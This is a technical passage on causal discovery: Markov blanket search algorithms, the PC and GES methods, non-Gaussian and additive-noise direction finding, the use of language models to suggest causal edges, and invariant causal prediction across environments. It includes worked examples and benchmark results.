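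The second step corrects an error in earlier methods of this kind. Peña, Björkegren and Tegnér showed in *Scalable, Efficient and Correct Learning of Markov Boundaries under the Faithfulness Assumption* that these methods can mistake some descendants of Y for its neighbours. Suppose that Y causes A, A causes D, and B causes both A and D. Conditioning on A blocks the chain from Y to D but opens the path through B, because A is a collider on that path. Y and D are independent only given both A and B, and B is not a neighbour of Y, so the search from Y never finds this set. The search from D finds it, because A and B are both neighbours of D. Aliferis and colleagues report that such cases are rare in practice.

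### How many tests, and how much data

IAMB calculates an association for every remaining variable each time it adds one. With 1,000 variables and a blanket of ten, this takes about 11,000 calculations if no unnecessary variable enters. Grow-shrink needs about 1,000 tests per pass through the variables. In the worst case, where nearly every variable enters, the number of tests grows with the square of the number of variables.

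The number of tests in a HITON-style search depends mostly on the number of neighbours, because each variable may need a test for every subset of them. Five neighbours have 32 subsets, so a search among 1,000 variables takes up to about 32,000 tests. With twenty neighbours, there are about a million subsets and up to about a billion tests. The search also has to run again from each neighbour.

In return, HITON-style searches can work with fewer records. Peña and colleagues describe a common rule for categorical data, which treats a test as reliable only if it has at least five records per degree of freedom. For yes-or-no variables, each additional conditioning variable doubles the degrees of freedom, so a test that conditions on ten variables needs 5,120 records, and one that conditions on 20 needs more than five million. The number of records that grow-shrink and IAMB need therefore grows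 exponentially with the size of the blanket. For a neighbours-first search, the number depends instead on the shape of the graph. If the graph is a tree, for example, the search never has to condition on more than one variable, however large the blanket is.

Peña and colleagues tested this with 500 records from a network of 441 variables. A variant of IAMB found 84% of the blanket members, and 82% of the variables it returned were correct. Their neighbours-first search found all the members, and 98% of the variables it returned were correct. On a network of 37 variables, the two methods found about the same share of members, but the neighbours-first search usually returned fewer wrong variables. The difference is much smaller with partial correlations, which lose less power as the conditioning set grows.

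### When there is more than one blanket

If X4 copied X1 exactly, Y would have two blankets, {X1, X2, X3} and {X4, X2, X3}, because X1 and X4 would each make the other redundant. Grow-shrink would keep whichever it tested first, so it might return X4 instead of the true parent, X1. The same can happen when one variable is a function of several others, such as a total and the items that add up to it.

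Statisticians call this problem a failure of the intersection property. The property holds if Y is independent of A and B together whenever Y is independent of A given B and of B given A. It is guaranteed if every combination of values has a positive probability (Lee, Krishnamoorthy and Piatkowski, 2026, *High-Order Markov Blanket Discovery via a k-Order Relaxation of the Faithfulness Assumption*). Exact copies violate this condition because they can never take different values.

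In a finite sample, near-copies cause the same problem. If the noise in X4 had a variance of 0.01 instead of 1, X4's correlation with Y would be 0.70, close to X1's 0.71, so X4 would often rank first in a sample of 100 records. Once X4 is in the set, the partial correlation of X1 with Y is only 0.10, which a test on 100 records can't reliably detect, so the search would usually leave out X1, the parent.

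Genetic data often contain many variables that carry the same information. *Analysis and Computational Dissection of Molecular Signature Multiplicity* uses multiple blankets to explain why different sets of genes can predict an outcome equally well, and introduces an algorithm, TIE*, that finds all the blankets. As *Extending greedy feature selection algorithms to multiple solutions* describes it, TIE* finds one blanket, deletes some of its members from the data and searches again. If the new set is as informative as the first, it counts as another blanket, and the search repeats until it finds no more.

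*Causal graph-based analysis of genome-wide association data in rheumatoid arthritis* applies TIE* to genetic variants. Under standard assumptions, each variant in the output is a parent, child or spouse of the disease, or is statistically equivalent to one. A researcher who has all the blankets is therefore kept from mistaking one arbitrary choice for the only answer, but the blankets do not show which of two equivalent variants is the cause.

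### Dependences that single-variable tests miss

All the searches above start by testing variables one at a time, which fails if variables matter only in combination. Let A and B be two fair coin flips, and let Y be their exclusive-or, which is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. A and B together determine Y, but Y is independent of each. Grow-shrink and IAMB add neither variable and return an empty set, and HITON discards both in its first step. Tsamardinos and Aliferis used this case to correct Margaritis and Thrun, who had assumed that grow-shrink works whenever the blanket is unique. Here A and B are the unique blanket of Y, but the distribution is not faithful.

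Effects that cancel can also lead a search to mistake a parent for a child. Suppose X raises Y directly by one unit, but also raises M by one unit, and M lowers Y by one unit. X and Y are then uncorrelated. Grow-shrink adds M first and then finds that X and Y are dependent given M, so it returns the right blanket. HITON discards X at first, then recovers it as a spouse because of this dependence. Its blanket is also correct, but it has labelled M as a child of Y when M is a parent.

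Exact violations of faithfulness are unlikely if effect strengths are drawn at random from a continuous range. But Lee and colleagues point out that small samples often produce apparent violations. In one of their examples, the target is 1 if exactly one of three coin flips is heads, with the result reversed 10% of the time. This distribution is faithful, and each coin has a correlation of about −0.2 with the target. A test at the 1% level detects such a correlation in only about 30% of samples of 100 records. Accordingly, grow-shrink found 28% of the blanket members with 100 records and all of them with 1,000.

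Their algorithm, kOMB, extends grow-shrink by looking for dependences that appear only when the test also conditions on up to k other variables. With k = 0 it works much like grow-shrink. With k = 1 it can detect exclusive-or, and with k = 2 its three-input version, parity, where the target shows whether the number of heads is odd.

Lee and colleagues scored the results with F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of returned variables that are correct) and recall (the share of true members found). On 100 records of noisy parity data, the average F1 was 0.03 for grow-shrink, 0.05 for kOMB with k = 1, and 1.00 for kOMB with k = 2. For "exactly one", the corresponding scores were 0.31, 0.68 and 1.00.

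They also compared the methods on 5,000 records from each of four standard test networks, looking for the Markov blankets of the ten variables with the most neighbours.

| F1 by network | Grow-shrink | HITON | kOMB, k = 1 | kOMB, k = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.82 |
| Insurance | 0.46 | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| Mildew | 0.29 | 0.49 | 0.62 | 0.44 |
| Barley | 0.21 | 0.34 | 0.52 | 0.31 |

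The variables in Mildew and Barley take many values, so conditioning on more of them leaves too few records per combination, and k = 2 does worse than k = 1. It is also slow, taking 336 seconds on Barley, compared with about one second for HITON. Searching a wide table exhaustively for large interactions is infeasible, because 1,000 variables form about 500,000 pairs and 166 million triples.

### Does knowing the blanket improve prediction?

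A model given every variable also has all the information in the blanket, so with unlimited data it could predict just as well. With limited data, the surplus variables cost accuracy because the model has to estimate a weight for each. Wan and colleagues give a formula for ordinary linear regression with Gaussian data. With p variables, n records and noise variance σ², a model whose variables include the blanket has an expected extra squared error of

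σ²p/(n − p − 1).

With 1,000 records, this adds 2% to the noise variance for 20 variables, 25% for 200 and about 400% for 800.

To measure the effect for other methods, Wan and colleagues built SCM3K, a set of 3,450 simulated prediction tasks. Each task has 1,000 records and between 40 and 1,000 variables besides the target. The data come from random causal graphs with six types of equations, some linear and some not. Wan and colleagues trained six prediction methods on all the variables and again on only the true blanket, which they knew from the graph. They then compared the errors on test data.

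| Method | Type | Median error reduction with the true blanket |
|---|---|---|
| Ridge | linear, shrinks weights but keeps every variable | 35% |
| MLP | neural network | 24% |
| TabICL | transformer pretrained on synthetic tables | 18% |
| TabPFN | transformer pretrained on synthetic tables | 12% |
| XGBoost | decision trees | 4% |
| LASSO | linear, sets many weights to zero | 2% |

LASSO and XGBoost gain little because they already select variables as they learn. The gains were small below 200 variables and largest in tables with many variables, most of them redundant. The graphs with 200 or more variables were also much sparser than the smaller ones, so the larger gains at that size are not due to the number of variables alone.

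In practice, the analyst has to estimate the blanket. Wan and colleagues tried grow-shrink, HITON-MB and GES, which searches for the whole causal graph that best fits the data. The last two columns of the table show how often a model trained on the estimated blanket had a lower error than one trained on all the variables.

| Variables | Search | Precision | Recall | Tasks completed | Better with ridge | Better with TabPFN |
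|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | GES | 0.83 | 0.33 | 98.9% | 6.7% | 1.1% |
| 40 | Grow-shrink | 0.84 | 0.69 | 99.4% | 48.6% | 20.7% |
| 40 | HITON-MB | 0.76 | 0.43 | 100% | 10.5% | 5.0% |
| 200 | Grow-shrink | 0.57 | 0.75 | 100% | 98.9% | 37.4% |
| 200 | HITON-MB | 0.82 | 0.49 | 98.9% | 58.0% | 1.1% |

GES completed only 9.4% of the tasks with 80 variables within the computing budget, and none with 100. Wan and colleagues put the limit for grow-shrink and HITON-MB at around 200 variables, so none of the three searches reached the widest tables, where the true blanket helps most. But at 200 variables, grow-shrink and HITON-MB still finished almost every task, in about eight seconds on average, so the study does not show how quickly they fail beyond that point.

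The results at 200 variables also show that recall matters more than precision. HITON-MB returned fewer wrong variables than grow-shrink but missed about half of the blanket, and its selections helped less often with both prediction methods. When Wan and colleagues removed members from the true blanket or added surplus variables to it, a missing member harmed prediction more than an extra variable did for every prediction method. They estimate that, for TabPFN, a selection must include about 80% of the blanket to do better than using all the variables. None of the searches reached that average recall at any table size.

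In the worked example, leaving out X3 raises the error variance by 0.17, and more data cannot reduce this increase. Adding X4 requires estimating one more weight, which adds only about 0.0005 to the error with 1,000 records, and this amount shrinks towards zero as the data grow.

It is less clear how much spouses matter in practice. In SCM3K, the parents and children alone predicted clearly worse than the full blanket, but Aliferis and colleagues found that the parents and children did almost as well on real datasets. Random graphs may contain more influential spouses than real systems do, and Wan and colleagues say that their results still need to be checked on real data.

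## How far can data from one setting tell causes from effects?

A search for the Markov blanket returns the target's parents, children and spouses without labels. Conditional independence tests can label some of them, because a collider produces a different pattern of independences from a chain or a fork. To label the rest, an analyst has to make assumptions about the equations behind the data or use knowledge from elsewhere.

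### The PC algorithm

The best-known method based on independence tests is the PC algorithm, named after Peter Spirtes and Clark Glymour. It assumes faithfulness, no unmeasured common causes and no selection. Colombo and Maathuis (2012), in *Order-independent constraint-based causal structure learning*, describe its three steps:

1. Draw an edge between every pair of variables. Remove the edge if the two are independent, then if they are independent given one neighbour of either, then given two, and so on. Record the set that made them independent.
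2. Find every pair A and C that have no edge between them but share a neighbour B. If B is not in the set recorded for A and C, then B is a collider, so draw A → B ← C.
3. Direct any further edge whose opposite direction would create a cycle or a collider that step 2 did not find.

Step 1 only needs to condition on neighbours because two variables with no edge between them are always independent given the parents of one of them. If the test results are correct, those parents remain among that variable's neighbours at every stage.

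In the worked example, the true graph is X1 → Y → X2 ← X3 with X1 → X4. If every test result is correct, step 1 reduces ten edges to four.

| Conditioning on | Edges removed | Edges left |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | X3 – Y, X3 – X1, X3 – X4 | 7 |
| one variable | X4 – Y and X4 – X2 (given X1), X1 – X2 (given Y) | X4 – X1, X1 – Y, Y – X2, X2 – X3 |

In step 2, Y and X3 share the neighbour X2, and they were independent without conditioning on it. X2 is therefore a collider, and the algorithm draws Y → X2 ← X3. X1 and Y are not colliders, because X1 is in the set that separated X4 from Y, and Y separated X1 from X2.

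Step 3 applies three rules:

- If A → B – C, and A and C have no edge between them, then B → C. Otherwise B would be a new collider.
- If A → B → C and A – C, then A → C. Otherwise there would be a cycle.
- If A – B, A – C and A – D, with C → B ← D and no edge between C and D, then A → B. If B caused A instead, C and D would both have to cause A to avoid a cycle, and A would be a new collider.

None of the rules applies in the example, because no arrow points into X4, X1 or Y. The final result is X4 – X1 – Y → X2 ← X3. This graph shows that X2 is an effect of Y, but not that X1 is a cause of Y, because three graphs fit the same independences: the true one, one with X4 → X1 → Y, and one with Y → X1 → X4.

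More tests would not help. In *Causal inference and causal explanation with background knowledge*, Meek (2013) proved that the three rules direct every edge that has the same direction in all graphs of the equivalence class. He also added a fourth rule for cases in which the analyst already knows some of the directions. In the example, knowing that X1 came before Y would be enough to identify X1 as a parent.

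PC's success therefore depends on which other variables are in the data. If Y had a second measured cause with no edge to X1, Y would be a collider between its two causes, and PC would identify both as parents. If nobody had measured X3, the data would contain no collider, and PC could not even identify X2 as an effect.

Greedy equivalence search (GES) compares graphs by a score instead of testing for independences. A common score, the Bayesian information criterion, rewards a good fit and penalizes extra parameters. As Ejaz and Bareinboim (2025) explain in *Less Greedy Equivalence Search*, GES starts with no edges, repeatedly makes the addition that raises the score most until no addition raises it, and then removes edges in the same way. All graphs in an equivalence class get the same score, so GES also leaves X4 – X1 – Y undirected.

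With unlimited data, GES and PC find the same equivalence class, but in practice GES often returns too many edges. Ejaz and Bareinboim simulated 100 datasets of 1,000 records from one graph and compared the edges that could be added at one step of the search. In 31% of the datasets, the best-scoring edge joined two variables that have no edge between them in the true graph. Their variant avoids adding an edge where the score already implies an independence. It was up to ten times faster than GES and made up to half as many errors.

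### Directing only the edges around the target

Finding the parents of Y does not require learning the whole graph. *Local Causal Discovery for Statistically Efficient Causal Inference* (Schubert, Claassen and Magliacane, 2026) describes a method called MB-by-MB, which finds Y's Markov blanket, learns the edges within it, and then does the same for nearby variables until it has determined the directions of Y's edges.

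Schubert and colleagues compared the number of tests needed to relate two chosen variables. In a network of 223 variables, an extended version of MB-by-MB ran about 2,800 tests on average, while PC ran about 69,000 for the whole graph. In a network of 44 variables, the figures were about 2,400 and 15,000. The difference can shrink if the decisive collider is far from the target, because the search must then follow a chain of edges to reach it.

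Local methods save computing time but cannot direct any edge that PC must leave undirected. Schubert and colleagues show that several published local methods can mistake a spouse for a neighbour because they look for separating sets only among the target's neighbours. Searching the whole Markov blanket avoids this mistake.

### What non-Gaussian noise adds

In the worked example, PC cannot direct the edge between X1 and Y, and neither could any other method that uses only these data. Because the variables are Gaussian and the equations are linear, means and correlations describe the data completely, and both directions fit them equally well. If the noise were non-Gaussian, the data could distinguish the two directions.

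Suppose that X causes Y through Y := X + N, where X and N are independent and each is 1 or −1 with equal probability. Regressing Y on X leaves the residual Y − X = N, which is independent of X. Regressing X on Y gives a coefficient of Cov(X, Y)/Var(Y) = 1/2 and leaves the residual

X − Y/2 = (X − N)/2.

If Y is 2 or −2, X and N are equal and this residual is 0. If Y is 0, they differ and the residual is 1 or −1. The residual is uncorrelated with Y, as in any linear regression, but it still depends on Y. Only the regression in the causal direction leaves a residual that is independent of the predictor.

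This holds more generally because Y and the backward residual are both mixtures of X and N. *DirectLiNGAM* (2011) uses the Darmois–Skitovich theorem, which implies that two mixtures of independent variables can be independent only if every variable they share is Gaussian. So in a linear model, the two directions are indistinguishable only if the cause and the noise are both Gaussian. *Causal Discovery beyond Conditional Independence* (2026) points out that a chain and a fork imply the same independences but produce different data if all the noise is non-Gaussian.

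LiNGAM stands for linear non-Gaussian acyclic model. As *AdaPS-LiNGAM* (2026) explains, the DirectLiNGAM algorithm looks for a variable that is independent of the residuals left when each other variable is regressed on it. Such a variable has no parents among those being considered. The algorithm subtracts its effect from the others and repeats the search until all the variables are in causal order. It then regresses each variable on those before it and drops unnecessary edges. If the noise in the worked example were uniform instead of Gaussian, this procedure would identify X1 as the parent of Y, given enough data.

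The answer can be wrong if the assumption is false. Suppose Y is really the cause and takes the values −2, 0 and 2 with probabilities ¼, ½ and ¼. X is Y/2 plus noise, where the noise is 1 or −1 with equal probability when Y is 0, and is 0 otherwise. The data have the same distribution as before, so the method again gives X as the cause of Y. No amount of data would reveal the error, which arises because the noise depends on the cause.

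Other violations are easier to notice. If the relationship is curved or a hidden variable causes both X and Y, the residual usually depends on the input in both directions. An analyst who tests both directions then sees that neither model fits, but software that only picks the better-fitting direction still returns an arrow. With Gaussian data, both models fit, and the choice between them is left to chance. *Goodness-of-Fit Tests for Linear Non-Gaussian Structural Equation Models* (2023) applies this kind of check to 99 real pairs of variables, separating those that fit a linear model, those that fit one only with a hidden common cause, and those that need a nonlinear method.

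### Curved relationships and the target's own equation

An additive noise model has the form Y := f(X) + N, where f can be any function and N is independent of X. If f is nonlinear, the direction is usually identifiable even with Gaussian noise. For example, let Y be X² plus a little noise, with X symmetric around zero. When we predict Y from X, the residual Y − X² has the same spread for every X. When we predict X from Y, the best prediction is always 0, because positive and negative values of X are equally likely. The residual is then X itself, which depends on Y because X is far from zero when Y is large.

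All these methods make assumptions about every variable's equation. *Structural restrictions in local causal discovery* (Bodik and Chavez-Demoulin, 2023) restricts only the equation of the target, Y. For example, it can assume that Y is some function of its parents plus independent noise. The other variables can follow any equations and can have hidden common causes, as long as no hidden variable causes both Y and one of its parents.

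A set of variables is plausible if a model of the assumed form, fitted to Y with that set as inputs, leaves noise that is independent of those inputs. The true parents always form a plausible set, so a variable that belongs to every plausible set must be a parent. The method returns these variables. For X1 → Y → X2, {X1} is plausible and sets containing X2 usually are not, so the method returns X1.

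In the Gaussian worked example, {X1} and {X2} are both plausible parent sets but share no member, so the method returns nothing, which is more cautious than picking a direction at random. The guarantee only holds if the target has at least one parent and its equation has the assumed form. Stricter assumptions let the method identify more parents but are more likely to be false.

*Causal Graph Learning via Distributional Invariance of Cause-Effect Relationship* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) presents a method, GLIDE, that tries to avoid assumptions about the form of the equations. GLIDE draws subsamples from one dataset so that the variables without parents are distributed differently in each. It then looks for the set of variables that, when conditioned on, makes the target's distribution change least between subsamples.

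With only two variables, subsampling alone cannot reveal which is the cause. Selecting records by X leaves the distribution of Y given X unchanged whether X is the cause or the effect, and the same holds with X and Y swapped. GLIDE therefore depends on a good estimate of which variables have no parents. Its main theorem also assumes that every spouse of the target has at least one parent. The worked example violates this assumption because X3, a spouse of Y, has no parents.

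### Accuracy where the answer is known

*Distinguishing cause from effect using observational data* (2014) introduced a benchmark of 100 real pairs of variables whose causal direction is known, such as a weather station's altitude and its temperature. Additive noise methods were among the best at identifying the direction, but according to the paper, statistically significant conclusions would require more pairs. The 100 pairs come from 37 datasets, so they are not all independent tests.

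Guessing which variable in a pair is the cause would be right half the time. In *Score-based Causal Learning in Additive Noise Models* (2013), a method based on additive noise identified 66% of 81 pairs correctly, and six methods scored between 58% and 75% on some of the pairs. *Cause-Effect Inference in Location-Scale Noise Models* (2023) reports 82% on 99 pairs, using a model that lets the spread of the noise depend on the cause. This more flexible assumption did better than additive noise. But researchers have developed methods on these pairs for years, so later scores may partly reflect tuning to the benchmark.

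Researchers usually test the recovery of whole graphs on data simulated from a published network. Kitson and Constantinou (2026), in *LLM-Augmented Causal Discovery*, did this for 26 networks of 8 to 70 variables, with 10,000 records in each dataset. They combined the results of PC and two score-based algorithms. The combined graphs contained 80% of the true edges, and 77% of these had the right direction. Wrong directions accounted for 60% of the false edges. Some of these errors are unavoidable, because graphs in the same equivalence class can differ in the direction of an edge, and the data cannot be used to distinguish them. Kitson and Constantinou expect worse results on real data, which have measurement errors, missing values and hidden common causes.

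Gene knock-out experiments allow causal estimates to be compared with the effects of real interventions. Colombo and Maathuis applied the PC algorithm to measurements of 5,361 genes in only 63 unmodified yeast organisms. They then ranked gene pairs by estimated causal effect and compared the ranking with the effects measured in knock-out experiments. The published ranking was significantly better than guessing. But when they listed the genes in 25 random orders, some rankings were much better than the published one and others were no better than guessing. Each order produced a graph with about 5,000 edges, but only about 1,500 edges appeared in every graph.

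The order matters because removing an edge changes which neighbours later tests condition on. With so few records, a mistake in one test can lead to many more mistakes. Colombo and Maathuis developed versions of PC that remove some or all of this order dependence.

### How simulated data can reveal the causal order

Simulated data can make a method look better than it is. Each variable in a simulation is typically a weighted sum of its parents plus noise, so variances tend to grow along the causal order. In the worked example, X1 and X3 have variance 1, Y and X4 have variance 2, and X2 has variance 4. Someone who knew where the edges were could direct all four correctly by pointing each arrow at the variable with the larger variance. This rule would even direct X1 – Y and X1 – X4, which PC leaves undirected.

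Variance is not a sound guide to causal order, because it depends on units. Expressing a length in millimetres instead of metres multiplies its variance by a million. *Beware of the Simulated DAG!* (2021) shows that variances tended to rise quickly along the causal order in 1,000 simulated graphs of 30 variables. A method that uses variances to infer the order can therefore score well on such data and fail on real data. The PC algorithm with partial correlations is not affected, because correlations do not depend on units.

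Scaling every variable to variance 1 removes this clue but leaves another. The share of a variable's variance that its parents explain also tends to rise along the causal order, from 0 for X1 to 0.5 for Y and 0.75 for X2. *Better Simulations for Validating Causal Discovery* (2024) finds that this pattern is harder to prevent and that its strength varies with the shape of the graph and the simulation method.

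Real systems do not reliably follow either pattern. *Unitless Unrestricted Markov-Consistent SCM Generation* (2025) cites two datasets with known causes. One contains river flows, where upstream water affects downstream stations, and the other comes from a Causal Chamber, a physical test rig in which researchers control the causal relationships. They were at opposite extremes on measures of both patterns. A high score on simulated data is therefore more convincing if the method also beats sorting the variables by variance or explained variance.

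### Directions from language models

None of these methods uses the meaning of the variables. A language model can suggest the direction of an edge from the variables' names, much as a doctor could direct an edge between smoking and lung disease without seeing any data. Kitson and Constantinou asked three inexpensive models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI for the edges of their 26 networks. The models' combined answers contained only 60% of the true edges, but 96% of these had the right direction. Weighting the data and the language models equally gave an average F1 of 0.76, compared with 0.66 for the data alone and 0.57 for the language models alone.

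The models were less reliable at telling direct causes from other relationships. Of their false edges, 31% joined a variable to one of its indirect effects and 30% joined two variables with a common cause, and either error can add a false parent.

Kumar, Adl Zarabi and colleagues (2026), in *From Causal Plausibility to Causal Reliability*, found more errors of direction when they asked models about one ordered pair of variables at a time. The 12 open-weight models they tested misclassified 36% of reversed edges and 40% of indirect effects as direct causes, compared with 28% of other pairs without an edge. The models' stated confidence was at least 80% in more than four-fifths of the errors on reversed and indirect relations.

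Asking the models to choose among the two directions and no edge did not consistently help. On the largest network, two of the four models tested this way found no edges in one of the two directions, so their answers seem to have depended on the order of the variables in the question. Agreement between differently worded prompts was a better guide than stated confidence. When Kumar and colleagues kept only edges on which at least 80% of the prompts agreed, the larger models' precision rose from 0.25 to 0.33.

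A model may also have memorized a benchmark from its training data. In *Realizing LLMs' Causal Potential Requires Science-Grounded, Novel Benchmarks*, Srivastava, Nagalapatti and colleagues (2025) gave a model each network's name and variables, but none of its edges. The model reproduced three small, widely used networks perfectly and scored between 0.36 and 0.49 on three larger ones. It scored zero on four graphs published after its training data ended. *Dynamic Expert-Guided Model Averaging for Causal Discovery* (2026) found that another model had memorized most of Asia, one of the small networks, but little or nothing of several others.

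*Bayesian Network Structure Discovery Using Large Language Models* (2025) argues that its model did not rely on memorized networks, because it made large errors when given restricted or altered descriptions of the variables. This evidence is weak because poor descriptions make a network harder to recognize as well as harder to reason about.

Kitson and Constantinou tried to prevent recognition by renaming the variables, for example changing "asia" to "endemic_travel". They then asked Claude Opus 4.5 to rate from 0 to 10 how identifiable each network still was. Several famous networks scored 9. Claude recognized one of them, Alarm, from its 37 variables and the groups they formed.

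These ratings had little correlation with how much the language models improved the combined graphs (0.14 and 0.18 for the two kinds of prompt), though with only 26 networks, a moderate relationship is still possible. From the published figures, the language models' own F1 scores with the shorter prompts averaged 0.53 on the 11 networks rated 7 or higher and 0.60 on the 12 rated 2 or 3. Recognition therefore does not seem to explain their success, although the recognizable networks were also larger on average and probably harder.

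The new names are also a concern because the model that wrote them had been given the true graphs. Some names, such as one for a clotting disorder "induced" by a vaccine, revealed a cause.

The newer graphs collected by Srivastava and colleagues are a better test, because the language model is less likely to have memorized them. The table shows F1 scores on data with nonlinear relationships. In the last row, PC could not remove edges that the language model had proposed, and it used the model's edge directions before its own.

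| Method | COVID-19, lungs (11 variables) | Alzheimer's (11) | Bus delays (11) | COVID-19, complications (63) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GES | 0.14 | 0.06 | 0.27 | not run |
| PC | 0.07 | 0.51 | 0.57 | 0.04 |
| LiNGAM | 0.28 | 0.55 | 0.59 | 0.01 |
| Language model | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.31 | 0.05 |
| PC + language model | 0.71 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.07 |

The combination did best on all four graphs, but every method failed on the largest. PC's scores in the table come from a test for linear dependence. With a kernel test, which can also detect nonlinear dependence, PC alone did better on the first graph (0.15) but worse on the other three.

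When a language model's edges are protected from removal, the wrong ones stay in the graph too. The GES variant of Ejaz and Bareinboim can instead start from the proposed edges and drop those that are inconsistent with the data, but this corrects only errors that change the equivalence class. If the proposed edges in the worked example included one from Y to X1, the resulting graph would fit the data as well as the true one, and the analyst would discard X1, the only real parent of Y.

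## How can data from several settings single out the parents?

The data in the worked example fit three causal graphs equally well, and in one of them Y causes X1. More records from the same source cannot rule that graph out, but records from a second environment can. An environment is a setting, such as a hospital, a period or an experiment, whose data may have their own distribution. Suppose something in the second environment raises X1 without changing the other equations. If X1 causes Y, Y rises too, and the regression of Y on X1 stays the same. If Y causes X1, the distribution of Y stays the same, and the regression shifts.

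The general rule, called the invariance principle, is that the target's conditional distribution given all its parents is the same in every environment, as long as the environments do not differ in the target's own equation. Changes to the other equations can affect how often a combination of parent values occurs, but not how the target responds to it.

### Invariant causal prediction

*Causal inference by using invariant prediction* (Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen, 2016) turned this principle into a method for finding parents. The analyst has to know which environment each record came from, but not which variables differ between the environments or why.

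A set S of variables is invariant if Y has the same conditional distribution given S in every environment. The null hypothesis for S is that S is invariant. In the linear version, this means that there is one vector of coefficients γ, equal to zero for all variables outside S, and one noise distribution F such that in every environment e

Yᵉ = Xᵉγ + εᵉ,

where εᵉ has distribution F and is independent of the variables in S. The method has three steps:

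1. Test the null hypothesis for every subset of the variables, including the empty set, at level α.
2. Keep the sets that the test does not reject.
3. Return the variables that belong to all of these sets. If the test rejects every set, return nothing.

The output Ŝ lies within the true parents PA with probability at least 1 − α, and the proof takes two lines. If the test does not reject PA, then PA is one of the sets in the intersection, so Ŝ ⊆ PA. The null hypothesis is true for PA, so

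P(Ŝ ⊆ PA) ≥ P(the test does not reject PA) ≥ 1 − α.

The number of tests doubles with each additional variable, but the guarantee needs no correction for multiple testing, because a false parent can enter the output only if the test wrongly rejects PA. Failing to reject any other set can only remove variables from the output. The proof also does not assume faithfulness.

Under the null hypothesis, Y is also independent of the environment label given S, so in principle any conditional independence test will do. Peters and colleagues propose two tests. The faster one fits a single regression of Y on S to all the data, then checks whether the residuals have the same mean and variance in each environment.

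### The worked example with two environments

The four variables in the worked example form 16 subsets. The table shows which subsets are invariant when one or two equations differ between environments.

| Equations that differ | Invariant sets | Output |
|---|---|---|
| X1 | the 8 sets that contain X1 | {X1} |
| X2 | the 8 sets that do not contain X2 | empty |
| X1 and X2 | {X1}, {X1, X3}, {X1, X4}, {X1, X3, X4} | {X1} |

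Suppose first that the second environment adds 2 to X1. The best prediction of Y from X1 is X1 in both environments. The best prediction from X4 changes from X4/2 to X4/2 + 1, so {X4} fails the test. Every set without X1 fails in the same way, and the method returns X1.

The set {X1, X2, X3} passes, even though X2 is an effect of Y, because the equation for X2 is the same in both environments. This set is Y's Markov blanket, and the predictor that used it failed when Y's effect on X2 reversed. A set that passes is invariant across the environments in the data, but it may not be invariant in a new environment that differs in some other way.

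If the second environment instead adds 2 to X2, the best prediction of Y from X2 changes from X2/2 to X2/2 − 1, which excludes X2. But Y has the same distribution in both environments, so the empty set passes and the output is empty. The output is empty whenever the target's distribution is the same in all environments. When both X1 and X2 shift, only sets that contain X1 but not X2 pass.

### Environments within one dataset

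An analyst can also create environments by splitting a single dataset on a variable that is not an effect of the target. In the worked example, she could separate the records with a positive X4 from the rest. Given X1, Y has the same distribution in both groups, and the method returns X1 if she leaves X4 out of the candidate sets. If she keeps X4 as a candidate, {X4} also passes, because the environment label adds no information about Y once X4 is known. The output is then empty.

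This split identifies X1 as a parent, which the PC algorithm could not do. The split can do so because the analyst has specified that X4 is not an effect of Y, which rules out the graph Y → X1 → X4. If that graph were true, the method would wrongly return X1 as a parent.

Peters and colleagues applied this idea to data on 4,739 American high school pupils to find what determines whether a pupil later gets a bachelor's degree. They split the pupils by whether the nearest four-year college was more than ten miles away. This distance precedes the degree, so it cannot be an effect of it. Of 8,192 candidate sets, 1,565 passed. The analysis identified two causes, the pupil's score on an achievement test and having a father without a college degree. Both are plausible, but there is no experiment to check them against.

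### The gene-deletion experiment

To check against real interventions, Peters and colleagues used measurements of the activity of 6,170 yeast genes. One environment consisted of 160 samples of unmodified yeast, and the other came from 1,479 strains that each lacked a different gene.

They needed the deletion strains both to find causes and to check them, so they divided the strains into three groups. To decide whether gene A affects gene B, they used the two groups that did not contain the strain without A. They also left out any strain without B, because deleting B is an intervention on the target. For each target, they used regression to select ten candidate genes, then tested sets of up to three. They kept a result only if some set fitted the data well and the method identified a single cause.

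A prediction counted as correct if deleting A moved B's activity into the top or bottom 1% of its range in unmodified yeast. About 9.2% of all pairs met this criterion. The method returned eight pairs that could be checked, and six were correct. Random guessing would give more than four correct pairs less than one time in a thousand. Four other methods, two based on causal graphs and two on correlation, each had one or two correct pairs among their eight highest-ranked.

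The results were less accurate when Peters and colleagues accepted models that fitted the data less well. The method then returned 21 pairs, of which nine were correct. The criterion also counts indirect effects, so meeting it shows that A is a cause of B but not that A is a parent of B. Eight pairs is also very few, given that the deletions could have been used to check about nine million.

### Which sets are invariant

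Patel (2026), in *What Environment Invariance Identifies*, states that if the target's own equation does not change and two further conditions hold, the invariant sets are exactly those that contain every parent of the target and none of its descendants.

- Parent activation: for every set that lacks a parent, the target's conditional distribution given that set differs between at least two environments.
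- Descendant activation: the same is true of every set that contains a descendant of the target.

A set that contains the parents and other non-descendants is still invariant, because the target is independent of its non-descendants given its parents. The parents are therefore the unique minimal invariant set, the only one from which no variable can be removed without losing invariance. In the table above, the first row satisfies only parent activation, the second only descendant activation, and the third both.

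The theorem's conditions are close to its conclusion, since they are requirements on which sets the environments must rule out. The theorem is useful mainly for explaining failures. For example, parent activation can fail even if the environments shift every parent. If the target levels off at high values of its parents, a large shift in one parent can push the target into the flat range, where the other parents no longer affect it.

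Parent activation can also fail because another variable can replace a parent as a predictor. *Convex Mixed-Integer Programming for Invariant Predictions from Multi-Environment Data* (Zhang, Mazumder and Taeb, 2026) gives an example in which Y has two parents, A and C, and a third variable, B, affects Y only through C. The environments change A and B but not the equation for C. B then predicts Y in the same way in every environment, though less accurately than C. Both {A, C} and {A, B} are minimal invariant sets, and the method returns only A.

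*Invariant Ancestry Search* (2022) takes the union of all minimal invariant sets instead of the intersection of all invariant sets. The union contains only ancestors of the target (its direct and indirect causes) and includes everything that invariant causal prediction would return. Here the union would be A, B and C. This is more informative about which variables affect Y at all, but it does not separate the parents from the indirect causes.

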